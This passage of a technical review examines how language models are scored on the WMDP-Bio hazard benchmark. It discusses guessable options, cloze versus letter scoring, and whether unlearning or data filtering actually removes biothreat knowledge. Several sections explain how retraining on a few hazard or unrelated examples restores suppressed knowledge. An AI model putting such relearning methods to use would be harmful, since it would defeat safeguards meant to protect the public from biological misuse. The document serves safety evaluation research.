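| By cloze scoring | 46.1% | 97% |
| By letter, after training on SWAG | 35.3% | 67% |
| By letter, after training on SciQ | 58.3% | 100% |
| By letter, after training on both | 57.9% | 100% |

The untrained model scored near chance (about 25%) when it answered by letter, so it seemed to know no school science. Cloze scoring showed that it knew a good deal. Examples in the prompt didn't help, but training on the two question sets more than doubled its score.

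At least part of SciQ's large advantage over SWAG came from teaching the format better, because SciQ also worked better on CopyColors, which needs no science. SciQ may also have taught the model some science. The format skill the model learned was somewhat narrow. After practice on four-option questions from both sets, its accuracy on CopyColors fell to 85% when there were ten options.

An even smaller intervention may be enough to teach a model a benchmark's format. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes freezing the model, with the aim of leaving its knowledge unchanged, and training only ten small vectors that are fed in with the question. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 42,000 numbers, or about 0.0006% of the parameters. The method doesn't protect against guessing, though, because those numbers could still encode a rule such as "prefer the longest option".

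Recalling a fact and recognising it among options also develop at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when these abilities appeared during pretraining. The model could complete sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps but needed 99,000 to answer multiple-choice questions. Once it had both abilities, a fact it had first retrieved in another kind of task became available in multiple-choice form by the expected time in 72% of cases, compared with 32% for sentence completion. A model may therefore recognise a fact that it can't produce, so a multiple-choice score can understate or overstate what a user could get from the model.

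Cloze scoring avoids the problem of letters but has its own weaknesses. In an example from Bunn and colleagues, a man's statistical model has failed, and the correct answer is that he is "disheartened". A language model may put most of its probability on "disappointed", which is not among the options, and so rate a wrong option such as "bored" above the right one. Cloze scoring may also favour answers of a certain length, and it can't handle "all of the above".

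Today's large models can mostly handle lettered multiple-choice questions, so symbol binding matters less for them. It matters more for small research models and models without assistant training. It could also affect a specialist model trained for a long time on plain papers, if that training weakened its ability to choose letters.

### Answering without the question

A model that has learned the multiple-choice format can sometimes pick the right letter without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it the same way on questions it had not trained on.

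| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of those options. The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. Options written by a language model may differ in style from those written by people, and a model can learn to detect the difference.

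Training made the model much better at choosing answers from the options alone. Without it, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro this way. Fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice biology questions could therefore teach it to recognise right answers by their wording, as well as teaching it biology and the test format.

These figures don't show how much guessing inflates ordinary scores. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can see the question may ignore clues in the options. They propose a method called answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer without seeing the options and a second model judges whether it matches the correct one.

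They tested this on competition maths problems, for which software can mark written answers reliably. They measured each method's agreement with that marking using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 even when the second model was small. Lettered multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options. Cloze scoring did worst, at 0.07, probably partly because it gives the model no room to work out an answer. That should matter less for a simple fact about a virus.

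The method also did well on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the researchers graded 800 answers by hand. But more than half the questions were unsuitable because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. A hazard benchmark would lose many questions for the same reasons. Written answers also make refusals possible again.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can get even more out of the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the scores of 27 models with and without options on 15 benchmarks. They defined a model's "exploitation" as

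*E* = (accuracy with options − 1/*k*) − accuracy without options × (*k* − 1)/*k*

where *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options. If it guessed at random on the rest of a four-option test, it would score 70%. If it actually scores 80%, *E* is 10 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, far more than random guessing would add. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. When models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose immediately, their multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to their scores without options.

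The usual WMDP-Bio method doesn't let the model compare the options in writing before it answers. If a tester lets a fine-tuned model reason first but scores the original model by the usual method, the two scores come from different tests.

### Guessable questions in WMDP

WMDP-Bio has the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the 1,273 questions right, or about 586, compared with 318 for random guessing. Correct answers often need qualifications that make them longer than the wrong ones.

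O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the benchmark's answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the chance level. All three chose the right answer on the same 405 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would be expected to be right on about 20.

The researchers removed those 405 questions, which left a "robust" subset of 868. By subtraction, the same three models would get roughly 27% to 34% of these right from the options alone, much closer to chance. But other models may be able to use clues in the options that these three didn't, especially if they have trained on similar questions. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag that other researchers had made harder to answer without the question. A model trained on the options still scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

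The second subset has 1,076 questions and uses cloze scoring. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that make no sense unless a model can see all the options, such as those with "all of the above" or "Which of the following is the most...?". They scored each answer to the remaining questions separately and corrected for length, because every extra word makes an exact phrase less probable. If a model gives each word of a ten-word answer a 50% probability, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.1%. Without the correction, it would score lower than a one-word answer with a probability of 5%.

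A model can't compare the lengths of options it never sees together, so this version should be much harder to exploit. The researchers' filtered models score no better than chance on it. However, correcting for length could itself favour long answers, because their later words are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. That would raise scores on a test where the longest answer is so often right.

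One of their failed experiments suggests that training can raise a model's score while teaching it little or nothing new. They had a language model rewrite documents about biological threats to make the contents false, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected this to lower the models' scores on biothreat questions, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place. In either case, a higher score after training on biology texts is weak evidence that a model learned the facts those texts were supposed to teach.

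The cybersecurity questions in WMDP may have a similar problem. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) used unlearning to suppress a model's knowledge and then retrained it on other facts from the same field. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven they examined. A gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers also looked at length only after asking a language model to search for patterns, so this is only weak evidence.

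They give one example of a guessable question that a choices-only test might not catch. It asks what the "-max_len" setting does in a program for testing software, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Someone who had never heard of the program could work this out from the setting's name. The name appears only in the question, so a model given only the options would not have that clue.

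### Format skill, flawed options and partial knowledge

A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question outright can still raise its score by getting better at using the answer format, exploiting flaws in the options (for instance, by choosing the longest), or using partial knowledge to eliminate some options.

Eliminating wrong options is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question when it draws on knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test asks which planet the moon Triton orbits and offers Mercury, Venus, Uranus and Neptune. Someone who knows only that Mercury and Venus have no moons can rule them out and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The test should give some credit for that knowledge. On a hazard benchmark, such partial knowledge might also be somewhat useful to an attacker, whereas a preference for long answers would not.

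Format skill is the easiest of the three to isolate, because researchers can teach it with unrelated questions or test it with a task like CopyColors. Flawed options and partial knowledge are harder to tell apart. The obvious method is a choices-only test, which assumes that a model can't apply its knowledge to a question it hasn't seen.

But knowledge of the subject can sometimes help even when the question is hidden. Consider the options "Bats are birds", "Spiders are insects", "Whales are mammals" and "Penguins live in the Arctic". Anyone who knows about animals will choose the one about whales, because the question was almost certainly "Which statement is true?". A choices-only test would count this as guessing, even though the options have no flaw and the answer depends on zoology. With other options, a model may be able to infer the missing question from what the options have in common,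 which also takes knowledge. By contrast, the test misses the kind of elimination in the Triton example, because knowing that two of the planets have no moons doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the question is about moons.

For the same reason, subtracting a choices-only score from the full score doesn't give the share of questions that a model knows. Suppose it scores 70% on the full test and 50% from the options alone. If it uses the clues in the options whenever it doesn't know the answer, then

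score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.5

where *k* is now the share of answers it knows, and *k* is 40%. If it ignores the clues when it can see the question and guesses at random instead, *k* is 60%. Neither figure is the 20% that subtraction would give, and the two test scores can't show which is right. The calculation also assumes that the questions a model knows are no easier to guess than the others.

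Picking the longest answer requires no knowledge of biology, so the 46% that this rule scores on WMDP-Bio must come from a flaw in the options. The few extra points that the three language models scored could come from subtler flaws or from knowledge of biology. Testing a small model that knows very little biology would help show which, because such a model could still learn to notice differences in wording.

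Raman and colleagues instead replaced the right answer in some questions with a statement that no other option is correct. A model that relies on length or style will tend to choose one of the remaining wrong answers, while a model that can rule them all out will choose the statement. One DeepSeek reasoning model chose the statement in 58% of the cases when that was the right answer and in only about 6% of the others. The method is flawed because reasoning models given only the options chose the statement 56% of the time, apparently treating the options as a possible trick.

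Suppose that fine-tuning on pathogen papers raises a model's full WMDP-Bio score by ten points and its choices-only score by eight. The model may have become better at spotting the test writers' habits, or it may have learned enough biology to recognise which options are true statements. To find out, the developer could rewrite the wrong options to match the right ones in length and detail, then retest both the fine-tuned model and the original. The gain should mostly disappear if it came from the writers' habits and remain if it came from biology.

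## Retraining models whose hazard knowledge was suppressed

Rewriting a test's options can show whether a gain comes from biology, but not whether the model learned that biology during fine-tuning or already knew it. Unlearning experiments address this more directly because they start with facts the model has been shown to know. Researchers train the model until it fails questions it used to answer correctly, then retrain it on material that doesn't contain the answers. If the model answers correctly again, the retraining can't have supplied the answers, so the model probably still stored them.

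This reasoning fails if the retraining material reveals some of the answers, or if the score rises for a reason other than knowledge, such as practice with multiple-choice questions.

### Splitting facts into independent parts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the model's final parameters should look the same whichever year is correct, apart from random variation in training. With θ for the original parameters, *U* for the unlearning process and *Y* for the correct answer, the information that the parameters carry about the answer should be zero:

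*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tried to recover the answers. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 facts each, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The parts had to be independent. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help you work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.

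One set contained 20th-century events and their years. Another came from MMLU, which the researchers grouped into broad categories so that the test questions covered a different field from the retraining questions. A third came from the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Many of these questions overlap, so strict filtering left only 785 of 3,260. The last set paired invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

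They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the target texts less probable while keeping other texts probable. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, the researchers limited the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

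They measured success on the fifth part of the facts as:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Accuracy on the historical dates came back even after the researchers had applied RMU strongly enough to ruin the model's performance on other material.

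A rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge returned, because it is the retrained model's score divided by the original's, and guessing alone earns 25%. If the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model scores 57% after retraining, the rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 80% of the original's lead over chance. A model that had lost everything would score 25%, which is a rate of 38%. Even so, most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove was still there.

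### Why the planted birthdays behaved differently

The recovery rate for the invented birthdays was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, rates that low are not far above guessing.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. Jain and colleagues had found something similar in their small counting models. Deeb and Roger's model learned the historical dates from many contexts during pretraining, but it learned the birthdays from a short fine-tuning run on isolated statements. Unlearning may therefore have erased the birthdays but only hidden the dates.

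A further experiment showed that retraining can recover planted facts when they are still present in the model. The researchers taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The result of the main experiment is therefore more likely due to erasure than to a general inability of retraining to recover planted facts.

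This comparison rests on one set of invented facts, and a small flaw in that set once produced false evidence of stored knowledge. In an earlier version of the paper, the birthdays came back after retraining. A reviewer asked about repeated names, and a few names did appear more than once, with different birthdays. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the information no longer came back when models were retrained after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

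### The case that recovery is an artefact of the test

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that retraining can raise a model's score even when the model has no stored knowledge to recover. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a question-answering dataset. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, was released before TOFU, so its training data could not have included these authors. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions, its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly.

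Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns that the questions share. The model could have learned to handle lettered options or to recognize the style of correct answers. It could also have learned plausible links, such as the kind of name that goes with a birthplace. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and a test that showed the model only the answer choices would have helped.

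A simpler explanation for the gain may also be that the model learned something useful about the people in the test. The paper treats each question as being about a different person, but there are ten questions about each author. If the researchers split the set by question, a random 500 would include at least one question about roughly 94% of the authors. Splitting the set by author would rule out this explanation.

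Their other main result is that measured recovery depended on the scoring method. They suppressed WMDP-Bio knowledge in Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, using RMU or negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to avoid particular answers. They then retrained the models. The retrained models tended to recover the original model's accuracy when scored on the answer letters, but showed no similar recovery under cloze scoring of the full answers, particularly with NPO.

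If the facts had become fully available again, both scores should have risen. A rise in the letter score alone suggests the model regained its skill with lettered options, or its ability to exploit clues in them. Many WMDP-Bio questions contain such a clue, because the right answer is so often the longest option.

A low cloze score doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because unlearning may still be suppressing the answer's wording after the model can again choose the right letter. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that such suppression can depend heavily on wording. It compared unlearned models with a reference model that had never learned the facts. Some models seemed adequately unlearned on the phrasings used in unlearning, but on new paraphrases their average loss was 2.82 nats below the reference's, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

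### The jump from 29.9% to 62.4%

The most disputed result comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They also used Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning, 29.9% after RMU, and 62.4% after retraining on five examples. Feng and colleagues describe these examples as material the model was supposed to keep, but in the original paper they come from the hazard texts that unlearning targeted. Retraining on unrelated material, in this case ten examples of ordinary biology, raised the score to 61.6%.

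| WMDP-Bio accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After five examples from the hazard texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After ten examples of ordinary biology | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The misdescription makes little difference to the argument. A rise of 32.5 points means about 414 more questions answered correctly, and five examples can't contain 414 separate answers. It remains disputed whether the model regained facts or only an ability to do well on the test.

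Two details of the RMU experiment weaken the format explanation. Łucki and colleagues retrained the RMU model on passages of text and used multiple-choice versions only for the other two methods, so the model's gain didn't come from practising with lettered questions. RMU had also lowered its MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%, so the model could still match answers to letters in other subjects.

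Clues in the options are harder to rule out. RMU disrupts the model's activity on hazardous biology, which could stop it from noticing that one option is longer as well as from recalling a fact. Retraining would then restore both abilities. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so that rule alone could account for roughly half of the gain. The gain is good evidence that the original model's ability to score 64% was still stored after RMU, but it doesn't show how much of that ability was knowledge of biology.

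### How well Deeb and Roger's design holds up

Deeb and Roger's experiment has several protections against these criticisms. They filtered out overlapping WMDP questions and gave the original model the same retraining as the unlearned one. If practice with lettered questions improved both models equally, the gain would not look like knowledge that only the unlearned model had recovered.

The historical dates are their strongest evidence. The options in the question about Juan Carlos I are 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973, so neither length nor style reveals the answer. A model might still learn which years tend to be right, but the researchers could check this with the birthday questions, which have the same form. They retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy across several training settings was 31.2% on the questions left out of retraining. That is about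 six points above chance, and part of the lead was probably luck because they chose the best result. Practice with the format and patterns in the years therefore raised accuracy very little.

Models treated with the two unlearning methods that left the birthdays forgotten received the same kind of retraining on multiple-choice questions, but their scores stayed low. If such retraining automatically made a model look knowledgeable, their scores should have risen too.

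The WMDP result is less secure. Filtering removed overlapping questions, but it wasn't designed to remove questions whose correct option can be guessed without knowing the fact, and the researchers scored only lettered answers. They also didn't retrain a model that lacked the WMDP facts, and retraining the original model can't replace that control. If, after retraining, the original scored 65%, the unlearned model 57%, and a model without the facts 45%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only 12 points of the unlearned model's score would be evidence of stored knowledge.

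### Why unrelated training restores suppressed knowledge

Work from 2026 suggests that many unlearning methods make a broad, shallow change that is easy to reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. This activity varies a great deal along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly moved the model along the shared directions, and retraining moved it back. Their theory gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction as approximately:

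share reversed = 1 − e^(−*c*σ²*t*)

Here σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, *t* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. When retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Different facts share the main directions, so training on one set of facts can restore another.

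Xiao and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's test on a filtered set of WMDP-Bio questions. The original model scored 64.0%, RMU lowered this to 26.7%, and retraining on the other questions raised it to 49.8%, recovering 62% of the loss. RMU had also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so part of the recovery could have come from repairing general damage. When they combined RMU with Sondej and Yang's CIR method, MMLU accuracy stayed at 63.7%. Retraining still raised the biology score from 27.9% to 47.6%, which repair of general damage can't explain.

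Other measurements suggest that RMU suppresses knowledge of a whole field. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its parameters. RMU changed it by 7.1% on the target texts, 6.0% on related texts that the model was supposed to keep, and only 0.2% on general text. The small difference between hazardous and ordinary material from the same field may explain how ten ordinary biology passages could undo the effect.

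*SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the hazard texts that researchers use for unlearning. An unlearning method that removed only the facts in those texts should not lower a model's accuracy on these questions. When accuracy falls almost to chance, the method has probably suppressed the subject instead of deleting individual facts.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on either the biology or the cybersecurity part of WMDP restored the model's answers on the other. Cybersecurity texts can't teach a model virology, so the recovery is strong evidence against new learning. Retraining on samples irrelevant to the forgotten material did not restore the knowledge. Material described as unrelated in these experiments can still have something in common with what the model forgot.

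Sentence structure may be one such link. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of some TOFU authors. They then retrained it either on other facts about those authors or on similarly worded questions about different authors. The similarly worded questions consistently restored more names, although they never mentioned the forgotten authors. Unlearning had suppressed each name less than the stock phrase that introduced it. When the researchers supplied that phrase, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time.

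Test format alone might explain this recovery, so Yoon and colleagues also tried a case in which the forgotten texts and the test looked different. They made a model forget passages from a review of enzymes that regulate blood pressure, then tested it with short questions. Retraining on text shaped like the passages restored far more than retraining on text shaped like the test questions. Recovery evidently depended more on reversing the original suppression than on preparing for the test. But the test had only five questions, and because the passage-shaped text still named one of the enzymes, the experiment didn't completely separate the effect of structure from that of topic.

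In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observed the same process in networks small enough to read directly. Each network learned several logical clauses, such as "these four inputs are all on". The researchers erased one clause, retrained the network only on the others, and counted how often it could again detect at least 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased clause.

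| Erasure method | Change to the stored clause | Networks that regained it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (reversing the original training) | Almost none | 46% |
| Subtracting the changes made by learning the clause | Almost none | 83% |
| Training a new network to copy only the other clauses | Nearly complete | 0% |

When researchers retrained networks from which the second method had erased a clause, the parameters moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during erasure, which random drift would not do. The new networks had never learned the missing clause, so there was nothing to restore in them. The networks in these experiments have only two layers, and their clauses are far simpler than facts about a virus, but they show how a model can recover something absent from its new training data.

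### When retraining fails

Some newer unlearning methods resist this kind of retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget five topics and retrained it on two of them. The model answered only 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Xiao and colleagues' best combination of methods lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. The model's MMLU score barely changed, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the low accuracy.

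These failures also count against the idea that any retraining on test questions produces a large apparent recovery. They are weaker evidence that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering one fact would not help recover the others. Although a successful recovery shows that something was stored, a failed one may only mean that the retraining didn't reach it.

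An unlearned model is a doubtful choice for the low-scoring group in known-groups validation, because its low score may show that unlearning worked on the test format while most of the knowledge remains in its parameters. If a developer then fine-tunes it on biology papers and its WMDP-Bio score doubles, the model may have learned nothing new from them. The increase also doesn't show how much hidden knowledge an ordinary model has, since nobody has deliberately suppressed that model's knowledge.

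A better comparison would give the same retraining to a model that never had the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this control for a simpler kind of model, which stores facts as links between entities. It also describes earlier work on image models, in which retraining on the remaining data restored forgotten knowledge in most unlearned models but not in models trained without that knowledge from the start. For WMDP-Bio, suppose the unlearned model gained 20 points and the model without the facts gained 5. About 15 points would then be evidence of stored knowledge, provided that both models started with the same score and the same skill at multiple-choice questions.

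## Training models that never read the hazard texts

A filtered model is pretrained on data from which researchers removed the texts on a given subject. Its pretraining data contains few of the texts with the answers, so later training has little to unlock. Most unlearning experiments lack such a model for comparison. If a filtered model's score rises after training on hazard texts, most of the gain must come from new facts, practice with the test format or better guessing. Researchers can also pretrain an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data to see how the filtered model would have scored if no texts had been removed.

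### The Deep Ignorance models

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a set of such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, came from more web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and a large collection of instructions and questions with answers. They trained one model on all of this text and the filtered models on what the filters left, repeating a little of it to reach the same total. The models were otherwise identical, so any sizeable difference in their scores should come from the missing documents.

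Both filters used a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on the benchmark's topics. This collection was released with WMDP and includes papers the question writers had used. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the annealing text a small classifier checked each flagged document. The filter kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents.

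In a test on labelled examples, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. It includes general terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immune complexes", so the strongly filtered model missed a lot of ordinary biology too. Its performance elsewhere dropped only slightly, with a score of 43.2% on MMLU, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model and 44.8% for the weakly filtered one.

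### Where the filtered models lost marks

The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any further training. The guessable questions are the 405 that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, and the robust questions are the remaining 868.

| Model | All questions | Guessable | Robust | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
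| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Gap between unfiltered and strong filter | 12.9 points | 24.2 points | 8.5 points | 11.9 points |

The strongly filtered model gave 98 fewer right answers than the unfiltered one on the guessable questions and 74 fewer on the robust ones, so a third of the test accounts for more than half of the loss. (Its published scores don't quite agree with each other. The two subsets add up to 500 right answers, while the overall score implies 508.)

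Removing biology papers lowered scores most on the questions that require the least biology. Other models could answer these questions without even reading them. A filtered model should be able to pick the longest option as well as an unfiltered one, so the 24-point gap suggests that the unfiltered model was using something it had learned from the removed documents, even on these questions.

That something could be a fact or just familiarity with how biologists write. One of the guessable questions is about what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses, and the correct answer is that it copies the virus's RNA. A model might have learned this in training, infer it from the enzyme's name, or choose the longest of the four options. The more biology a model was trained on, the more of these methods it can use. The three models that picked out the guessable questions were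 presumably trained on plenty, so the set probably includes some questions that are easy for anyone with a general knowledge of the field.

Much of the pattern also comes from the different starting scores. The unfiltered model scored 48 points above chance on the guessable questions and only 18 points above chance on the robust ones, so its score could fall much further on the guessable ones. The strong filter removed a similar share of the model's lead over chance on both sets, 50% on the guessable questions and 47% on the robust ones.

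The weak filter removed 34% of the lead on the guessable questions and 51% on the robust ones. The two filters differed only in the annealing phase, where the weak one let through documents that used the listed terms harmlessly. These documents seem to have helped on guessable questions, where the weakly filtered model did 7.7 points better than the strongly filtered one, but not on robust questions, where it did slightly worse. Perhaps ordinary biology text helps a model recognize plausible answers without teaching it the correct ones. But O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model with each filter, and the 7.7-point gap is 31 questions.

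The cloze scores are the best evidence that filtering removed knowledge. Cloze questions leave much less room for guessing, and the strongly filtered model's score on them fell to chance. On the robust questions with lettered options, both filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because they could rule out some wrong answers.

### Checking for lack of practice

The filters could also have lowered scores by removing most of the multiple-choice questions about biology, which might have left the filtered models with less practice on such questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that the word list flagged.

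| Accuracy on robust questions | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 points |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 points |
| Gap | 9.68 points | 9.79 points | +0.11 points |

Each model got 17 or 18 more questions right, so the gap between them barely changed. If the filtered model had scored lower because it lacked practice, it should have gained more than the unfiltered model, as the older models did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it most likely scored lower because it lacks the knowledge.

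Both models had already had a lot of practice, though. The annealing text included 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of instructions and questions in many formats, and the extra material added less than half a percent to that. The check therefore shows that neither model was short of practice, but not how much practice matters to a model that has had none. It also covered only the robust questions, and more practice might have changed the gap on the guessable ones, where skill at choosing among the answer options matters more.

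A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. They report that the filtered models scored near chance on these questions but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filtered models could evidently read technical biology and match an answer to its letter, so they scored poorly without the abstract because they lacked the information.

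### Training on the missing papers

O'Brien and colleagues next trained the models on the WMDP papers themselves. Training made two passes through the papers, totaling about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The benchmark's questions came from these papers, so the training text could supply many of the answers.

Every model's score rose, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. If they mean the unfiltered model before it had any extra training, the strongly filtered model gained less than 12 points under cloze scoring and less than about 9 on the robust questions.

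Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment differently, citing it as showing that up to 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance. The two accounts may use different baselines. If training on the papers also improved the unfiltered model, the filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's original score and still trail its new one.

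The speed of the gain is less open to dispute. The researchers gave other copies of the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity much as RMU does. These copies returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training on the papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training. Based on the experiments on unknown facts, we would expect this slow improvement if the filtered models were learning the material for the first time.

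The two kinds of model differed even more clearly when the researchers trained them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The safeguarded copies quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles can't have taught virology, so the safeguarded copies must have kept whatever had produced their original scores. The filtered models had nothing similar to recover. Łucki and colleagues' retraining experiments needed this kind of control, although this one used a different suppression method and different models.

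The unchanged scores also mean that further training alone doesn't raise a filtered model's WMDP-Bio score, so the gain from the papers had to come from something in them. The papers are scientific prose, so they gave the models no practice with multiple-choice questions. New facts are the most likely source of at least part of the gain, but the papers also taught the models more of the language of biology, which may help with guessing. Training another copy on ordinary biology papers, such as the 66,360 in the WMDP collection, would help separate these two effects.

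A further test shows that scores on lettered questions can rise without a model learning new facts. O'Brien and colleagues looked for small changes to a model's internal activity that made it answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. Scores on lettered questions rose surprisingly far, even for the filtered models, but cloze scores did not. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

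### Training on false biology

The experiment with deliberately false texts points to the same weakness. Scores often rose when the researchers expected them to fall. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways and mixed the rewrites into the annealing text of strongly filtered models. The first version left common knowledge alone but replaced advanced details with believable errors and some made-up words. The second kept the subject of each passage but buried it in misplaced school biology, as in the sample passage that calls the anthrax bacterium a "mitochondrial virus".

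As intended, models that had read the false texts improved slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions when they later trained on the real papers. The unexpected gains came in the other tests. The models' new familiarity with biological language may have helped them exploit clues. The researchers also suspect that the models didn't form consistent false beliefs because each document was rewritten separately.

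The first version could have taught some true biology, since it kept common knowledge on purpose. The second is less likely to have done so, because it was meant to be close to nonsense. But even nonsense about anthrax repeats the words that tend to appear near "anthrax", and these associations may be enough for a model to rate one answer option above another. This explanation also fits the weakly filtered model's advantage on guessable questions. It fits any gains under cloze scoring less well, although familiar wording could still make a right answer more probable.

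A developer could turn this failure into a control by training one copy of a model on real papers and another on falsified versions of them. Any gain that both copies made would have little to do with the facts in the papers. Subtracting the second copy's gain from the first's would give only a rough estimate of what the first copy learned from those facts, because the second copy might pick up wrong answers that lower its score and make the difference too large.

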